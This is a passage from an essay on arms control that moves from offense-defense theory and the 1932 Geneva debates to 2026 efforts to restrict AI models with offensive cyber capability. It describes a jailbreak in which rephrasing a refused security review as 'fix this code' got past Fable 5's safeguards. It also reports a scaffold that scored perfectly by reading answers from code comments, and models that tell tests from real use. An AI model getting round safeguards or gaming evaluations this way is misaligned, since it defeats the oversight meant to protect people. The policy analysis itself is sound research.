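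One is the offense-defense balance, which is how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Jervis divided it into a question about money and a question about timing. The question about money is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough and one state adds $100 million to its forces, its rival can restore its safety with $50 million. The first state can answer that with $25 million, and the race dies out after the two have spent about $200 million in total. If the defender needs $1.50 for each dollar, the responses grow to $150 million, then $225 million, and the race has no natural end.

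The question about timing is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, a crisis can become a war that neither side wanted. Jervis thought this had happened in 1914, when governments believed the army that moved first would gain a decisive lead. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. The navies behaved differently, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it hopeless to attack a fleet in port. Jervis drew here on George Quester's *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977), and also cited it for the claim that states expecting short wars must recruit their allies in advance. For Geneva he relied on Boggs.

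The other variable is distinguishability, or whether observers can tell the weapons and postures used for defence from those used for attack. When they can, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning when it acquires weapons for attack. Peaceful states can also agree to ban such weapons, as President Franklin Roosevelt urged in a message to the Geneva conference in 1933. Together, the two variables produce four situations.

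| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Even peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. | A security dilemma remains, but states can often be safe together. Jervis thought this the most common case in history. |
| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

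The reformers of 1932 hoped to shift the balance toward defense by identifying offensive weapons and abolishing them. States need this method most in the doubly dangerous case, where offense has the advantage and offensive weapons are hard to distinguish from defensive ones. But the method is least available there, because states cannot tell which weapons to abolish.

Jervis's example shows how hard it can be to say which situation states are in. He thought Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous case because leaders overestimated the advantage of attacking and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures. If they had understood their weapons, he thought, Europe would have been doubly stable. Yet elsewhere in the article he wrote that nobody could have distinguished offensive from defensive weapons and strategies in Europe for most of the period from 1871 to 1914.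 If that is right, a better understanding of machine guns would have changed leaders' view of the balance but might not have made the postures easier to tell apart.

Jervis accepted the lesson from Geneva that no simple definition of an offensive weapon was possible and that some cases, such as warships and tactical aircraft, could not be decided. But he agreed with Simon that other cases were clear. He considered a weapon purely defensive if it could keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. He therefore counted fixed guns and forts as defensive, along with Russia's broad railway gauge, which hampered any army trying to cross the border by train. He thought weapons that depend on surprise were almost always offensive. He also noted that most nations at the interwar conferences had agreed that heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns were especially valuable to an attacker.

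That agreement was narrower than his sentence suggests, since the experts were unanimous only about the largest guns and never settled how heavy a "heavy" tank was. Jervis also doubted the American delegates' argument for the ban, which was that tanks and mobile artillery had given the advantage back to the attacker and so made disarmament urgent. He called this a minority view that the Americans themselves may not have believed.

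Nuclear weapons reversed one of the three criteria. In 1932 most statesmen considered weapons that threatened civilians offensive. Jervis argued that when neither side can protect its cities, a missile aimed at a city is defensive, because its owner can credibly use it only in response to an attack. A system for shooting down missiles becomes offensive, since a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to threaten others.

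### Objections to the theory

Jervis wrote that a peaceful state might need offensive weapons to recover lost territory, help an ally, or force an enemy to make peace. An aggressor also needs defensive weapons to guard one frontier while it attacks across another. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem clearly defensive. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would realise that France could not come to their aid. Jervis therefore accepted Churchill's objection as a limit on the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, but not as a refutation of it.

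In 1984, Jack Levy showed that scholars had defined the offense-defense balance in incompatible ways: by how easily an army can conquer territory, by the characteristics of its weapons, by the relative cost of attack and defense, or by the advantage of striking first. A claim that attack has the advantage may be true on one definition and false on another. For example, two states with vulnerable nuclear missiles have a strong reason to strike first, even though neither can occupy the other's territory. Evidence gathered under one definition therefore cannot support a theory that uses another. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in its existing form.

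Sean Lynn-Jones replied in the 1990s that offense-defense theory does not depend on classifying individual weapons as offensive or defensive. Both sides can use a tank, but its invention may still help attackers more than defenders. His *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* describes the theory as a collection of hypotheses about the effects of the offense-defense balance, which does not commit its supporters to a list of offensive weapons.

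Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann made the same reply more precise in 1998. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $300 million to overcome defences worth $100 million, the ratio is three and defence has a large advantage. They calculated the ratio for a particular pair of states, because geography matters, and assumed that both would use their forces as well as possible. An analyst could then judge the tank without deciding whether it is offensive in itself, by comparing the cost of invading France when both sides have tanks with the cost when neither does.

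Germany had come close to this approach in its proposal of 14 June 1932, when it asked what weapons would most help an attacker to succeed quickly "without prejudice to their defensive purposes". But the new definition makes measurement harder, because an analyst has to predict the outcome of a war that has not happened, and that outcome depends on how commanders fight. An army that holds a deep position and keeps reserves for a counter-attack is much harder to break than one that spreads the same weapons along the frontier. Glaser and Kaufmann's assumption removes this difficulty from the definition, but a government deciding whether to give up its tanks still has to guess how well its own generals and the enemy's will perform.

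Even if the balance between attack and defence could be measured, it might not affect the chance of war much. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railways, the artillery and small arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology occasionally favours attack or defence, but leaders' perceptions of the balance have little effect on whether they go to war. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still treats whether a meaningful balance exists as an open question, although policy debates about East Asia and cyber weapons rely on the idea.

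*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) challenges the assumption that every step towards defence is an improvement. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. They do worse when attack has a large advantage, because war is likely, though such wars tend to be short and do relatively little damage. They do worst in between, where they need large armies to deter an attack and the wars that break out are long and destructive. If Liddell Hart was right that defence already had the advantage in 1932, a ban on heavy guns and tanks would have moved Europe towards the best case. If the Americans were right that attack had regained a large advantage, half-measures could have moved it towards the worst.

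### Treaties that drew other lines

The Washington agreements of 1922 had already limited attack without classifying weapons as offensive or defensive. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Jervis explains that Japan would then be too weak to fight the American fleet far from home, while the Americans would lack secure bases for an attack on Japan. He elsewhere calls fortifications the clearest example of a defensive weapon, but the agreement restricted them because a fortified base close to another country can support an attack on it. The arrangement held until the 1930s, when Japan decided it wanted more than the security of its home islands.

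Treaties on chemical and biological weapons define what they ban by its purpose. The 1899 Hague declaration banned projectiles that spread poisonous gas, but in April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a committee of experts at the Washington Conference concluded that states could not restrict the manufacture of gases with peaceful uses, or ban some gases and not others based on their effects. It recommended only a ban on using gas against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegate Elihu Root set the recommendation aside and won a treaty with a general ban on using gas, but the treaty failed.

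The general purpose criterion, which bans a substance or device according to the purpose it serves, answered the experts' objection. The Trench traces its first full statement to the draft treaty before the 1932 conference. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies it to possession as well as use. States may not develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar rule for toxic chemicals. A factory may therefore hold a dangerous chemical if the kind and amount fit its business, and an inspector can check both before a war begins. The convention also lets police use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare, the same solution the chemical committee reached in 1932.

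A rule about purpose works only as well as the means of discovering that purpose. The 1993 convention lists chemicals that states must declare, and it created an organisation that inspects chemical plants. The 1972 convention has no inspectors, and Ford notes that the Soviet Union kept an illegal biological weapons programme after joining. The method also suits weapons that states are willing to give up completely. It would do little to restrict tanks, because every army can truthfully say it keeps them for defence.

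The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, limited the number of tanks instead of banning them. It was meant to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive. It allowed each alliance 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The treaty covered the weapons most useful for a large attack, as qualitative disarmament would have done, but let both sides keep equal numbers of them for defence.

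The negotiators still had to define a tank. They settled on an armoured vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes with a fully rotating gun of at least 75 millimetres, and they counted artillery from 100 millimetres upwards. The 1932 experts had disputed limits in the same range, but the exact figures mattered much less in 1990 because nobody had to believe that a 17-tonne vehicle was more aggressive than a 16-tonne one. A vehicle just too light to count as a tank usually counted towards the limit on other armoured vehicles, so a state gained little by building vehicles just below the threshold.

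The two alliances also had far better reasons to agree than France and Germany had, since the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union could no longer afford its army. They destroyed tens of thousands of weapons under the treaty and inspected one another's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2007. It withdrew in 2023, while it was fighting a large war in Ukraine, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty too.

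## Attempts to define and restrict offensive AI capabilities

The negotiators of 1990 could weigh a tank and measure its gun, but a government that wants to restrict an AI model's offensive capabilities has to restrict skills that are often useful to both attackers and defenders.

The overlap between offensive and defensive capabilities is clearest in work on software flaws. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. Anyone who wants to repair or exploit a flaw has to find it and understand how it can be triggered. A programmer then has to change the code without breaking anything else, while an attacker writes code that exploits the flaw. Defenders often write a small exploit too, to prove that the flaw is real and that the repair works. A published repair can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw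 is in copies that have not been updated.

An "offensive capability" could mean any ability to find software flaws, or only the ability to turn them into working attacks without an expert's help. The broader definition covers most good coding assistants.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, but not the public, access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the model as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On 9 June the company released a successor in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public.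 The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

Fable 5 was available for three days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on 11 June about its researchers' report of bypassing the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. The next afternoon the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying either version to any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites legal commentators who observed that the United States had never before enforced export controls against access to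 a running AI model.

The order did not explain the danger. The fullest account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security company founder whom Anthropic asked to review it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the researchers gave Fable code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues, which it refused to do. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it produced repairs. The researchers turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris adds in her own post for Luta Security that the researchers had planted some of the flaws.

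Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Fortune (2026) reported that officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic judged what Fable had done in the test, while the officials seem to have judged what the underlying model might do once its safeguards failed.

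Anthropic had good evidence on the narrower question. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including older and smaller ones and a Chinese one. About 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter. But these comparisons covered only the flaws in the Amazon report, so they could not rule out that the same wording would get more out of Fable on harder code.

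The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had correctly argued that any attempt to fix the problem would weaken the model for defenders, but she was wrong, at least about this technique, that nobody could meaningfully fix it.

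### "Fix this code" and the three criteria

The parties to this dispute did not invoke the three criteria set at Geneva in 1932, but applying those criteria leads to much the same trouble. A request to repair code is hardly "specifically offensive in character", since defenders make such requests every day. Whether it is effective against national defence depends on the code. A flaw in a hobbyist's program threatens nobody, while an unknown flaw in a power grid's software could matter to a whole country, yet the user would type the same three words in both cases. The danger to civilians also depends on the code, and on whether the user installs the repair or exploits the flaw. The experts of 1932 disagreed about whose fortifications a gun threatened, but they could at least measure the gun.

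Each side could have used the word "most" in the criteria to support its case. Anthropic could have argued that Fable's answers were not the most dangerous available, because weaker models gave the same ones. The officials could have replied that Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

### Restricting a model

Project Glasswing and the June directive both restricted particular models. A government can easily name a model, and withholding it gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers can use the model too. Riegler and colleagues consider such restrictions insufficient but accept them as a rational precaution, because a developer cannot foresee everything that other people will get a model to do. Testing before release may also miss dangerous capabilities, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models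 had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

How long a restriction on a model can delay the spread of its capabilities depends on how far ahead of other models it is. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By the end of that month the institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on expert tasks, at 71.4% against 68.6%.

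The next challenge was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July with open weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run it, and no government can withdraw it. In British and American tests reported by Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. On a set of 41 recent flaws in a browser component, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models averaged about 20. The closed models still had a large lead, but the testers had switched off the safeguards that apply when the public uses them. Anthropic had predicted, according to the trade publication SC Media, that other companies could release models of this class with fewer protections within six to twelve months.

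A list of named models can also be arbitrary. The security news site CyberScoop noted that the directive left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help in finding and repairing flaws. One alternative is a general threshold. An American rule of January 2025 covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but the next administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that such thresholds miss small systems built for one military task. It cites Ukrainian forces, which use modest hardware to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models.

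### Choosing the users

Differential access means giving a capable model to chosen users, such as defenders, before or instead of the general public. Researchers who developed the idea in 2025 proposed promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. They listed offensive and defensive capabilities separately but noted that the two overlap significantly, and they advised developers to consider both uses.

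| In attack | In defence |
|---|---|
| Gathering information about a target | Monitoring one's own systems and outside threats |
| Developing malicious software | Developing and automating security software |
| Staying hidden during and after an operation | Detecting intruders and responding to them |
| Finding a way into a system | Removing weaknesses from software and networks |

If attackers and defenders use the same skills, developers are left mainly with checking who the user is. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme does this. According to the blog Security Point Break (2026), it gives verified defenders more permissive models, and it offered the most specialised one in a limited preview to those responsible for critical infrastructure. This approach also avoids a danger of blanket restrictions, under which attackers could obtain a similar model elsewhere while defenders go without.

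But a company has to know who its users are. The June directive also divided people by identity, in this case nationality, and it shut everyone out because Anthropic could not apply the test. Vetted users become attractive targets for thieves who want the model. Schools, hospitals and water utilities, which attackers often target, may lack the staff to qualify for access or to use it. The 2025 proposal therefore favoured software suppliers and security firms whose work protects many others.

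Deciding whom to trust is partly political. American agencies disagreed even about Anthropic, according to SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools*. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk, while the National Security Agency reportedly obtained an exemption to keep using Mythos. Allied governments had no exemption from the directive at first, and the French president warned that Europeans could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

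### Judging intent and effect

In January 2026 Gupta and Reddie proposed a definition of AI weaponization that does not depend on a model's size. It covers the intentional use of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict. It also covers systems that have the "objective immediate capability" to do these things or that materially help someone else do them. The capability must be available immediately or after inexpensive modification, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets would not count.

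The definition can cover a small targeting system that a compute threshold would miss, and exclude a large harmless model. It is based on the laws of war, which regulate weapons according to their effects and use. Under the proposal, independent laboratories would test what systems can do, for example by asking them to produce working exploits in a closed environment, and export rules would be updated based on the results.

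Because Gupta and Reddie's definition uses the word "or", capability alone is enough to meet it, whereas the general purpose criterion bans a chemical only when somebody holds it for a prohibited purpose. A system able to generate exploits for unknown flaws counts as weaponized whatever its developer intended, and their examples of material help include a model that discovers flaws on its own. Read literally, the definition covers the models that Glasswing's partners use to protect their software. Gupta and Reddie had a good reason to include capability, since intent is hard to prove and a rule that applies only after misuse comes too late. But including it brings back the dual-use problem that a test of intent would have avoided.

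Export controls had run into this problem before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some forty states, added "intrusion software" to its lists. The wording also covered researchers who shared information about software flaws across borders to get them fixed. Moussouris helped renegotiate the wording, and the members added exemptions for such work in 2017.

### Measuring the added harm

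After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The scale runs from 0, for a finding of no consequence, to 4, for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The score combines four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other three factors. Reviewers may raise a score but may not lower it.

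Anthropic illustrated the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have scored high, but the same jailbreak leading a model to find it today would score 0, because every scanner detects it. Anthropic does not refer to offense-defense theory, but its question resembles the one Glaser and Kaufmann asked about the tank, which was how much easier attack becomes once the weapon exists.

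This approach suits the June case well. If Anthropic's tests were right and weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the finding would score 0, and blocking it would mainly inconvenience defenders. Anthropic follows the same reasoning in its rules for Fable. It aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and it treats the repair of simple or known flaws as harmless. Even so, it designed the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

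Because the baseline moves, however, each time a less careful developer releases an equally capable model, the score for everyone else falls, even if the world has become more dangerous. The scale can show that one more jailbreak adds little harm, but not whether the existing harm is acceptable. It also depends heavily on the scorer's judgment. Anthropic drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, all of which have an interest in the result, but invited outside criticism.

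### Whether the model or the scaffold has the capability

All these methods depend on measuring what a model can do. Riegler and colleagues tested how much of a measured capability comes from the model and how much from its scaffold (the software, tools and instructions built around it). They wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws in it, and searched for them with a 1.2-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop. The scaffold matched suspicious patterns in the code, supplied test inputs the researchers prepared by hand, and used a standard tool to detect errors as the program ran.

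With the full scaffold, the system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. The researchers then removed the handmade parts and ran the same model on the same program. The model failed the stricter test, which was to trigger a crash, for all nine flaws. It passed the looser test, which was to point to the right line of code, for two flaws, and correctly named the type of only one. Conventional tools had done almost all the work in the successful run, and another part of the system had already found the only flaw credited to the model.

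The score of nine out of nine is weak evidence of how the scaffold would perform on other software, because the researchers had improved it over five versions against those same flaws. One early version got a perfect score by reading the answers from comments in the code. The gap between the two runs is more informative, although it comes from one program and one model. The researchers did not test whether a larger model would need the scaffold, but they cite other work in which the same frontier model passed between 20% and 80% of a set of tasks depending on its scaffold.

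The small model in this experiment was nearly useless without months of expert work, which might reassure supporters of restricting models. Riegler and colleagues answer that the state-backed groups and organised criminals that most worry governments have such experts, and that anyone can copy a scaffold once somebody publishes it. They conclude that model restrictions are necessary but not sufficient, and that whoever builds the scaffold should have a duty to assess the whole system. European guidance generally treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and a scaffold uses no training compute.

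They also found that a successful jailbreak may do no harm. In a separate experiment, they made 225 automated attempts on each of two older models and had an AI model judge the answers. The judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but a researcher who read those answers found nothing that would help someone cause harm. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9% and the researcher's was 45.8%. The judge had often mistaken neatly formatted refusals for compliance. Only one person read the answers, but three automated graders using a stricter published method ranked the models in the same order. Based on the AI judge's counts, a rule that rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both.

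### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The case for giving defenders these models depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that frontier models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them, though they give no figures for the gap. AI can help with repairs. In a competition that the American military research agency DARPA ended in August 2025, automated systems found and patched flaws in real open-source software. A month earlier, Google's Big Sleep system had identified a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in the SQLite database engine, in time for its developers to patch it.

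But somebody still has to test a repair, release it and install it on every affected machine. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-assisted attacks observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched systems. In those cases, a repair often already existed. They expect well-resourced defenders to gain from AI while organisations with old systems and few staff fall further behind. This follows Rebecca Slayton's 2017 argument that the cyber offense-defense balance depends on what it costs particular organisations to build and manage their skills.

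In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe extended offense-defense theory to cover growing investment by both sides, and their argument was more hopeful. When both sides first search harder for software flaws, attackers gain because they find some that defenders have missed. If the investment continues, defenders eventually gain because they have already found all but a few of the flaws. AI could speed up both stages, but defenders will benefit in the second only if they repair flaws about as quickly as they find them.

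### Other approaches to arms control

Writers on AI and arms control have drawn more on offense-defense theory and the general history of treaties than on 1932. In a 2023 article, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe used "distinguishability" to mean how easily observers can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, a different sense from Jervis's. They argued that agreements are hardest to reach when the uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy, because inspectors would have to see so much that they would learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. By that reasoning, software that repairs code is among the hardest things to control. In 2022, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed many past agreements and concluded that success depends on whether states want a restriction and can make it work.

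Governments have come closer to a shared definition in talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. A 2025 draft text describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and attack it, without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This definition does not separate offensive from defensive weapons, as the 1932 conference tried to do, so it could cover both a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts soldiers. The draft would prohibit weapons that nobody could use without breaking the laws of war and regulate the others. The negotiators needed consensus and were due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. In early December 2026, no treaty on autonomous weapons was in force.
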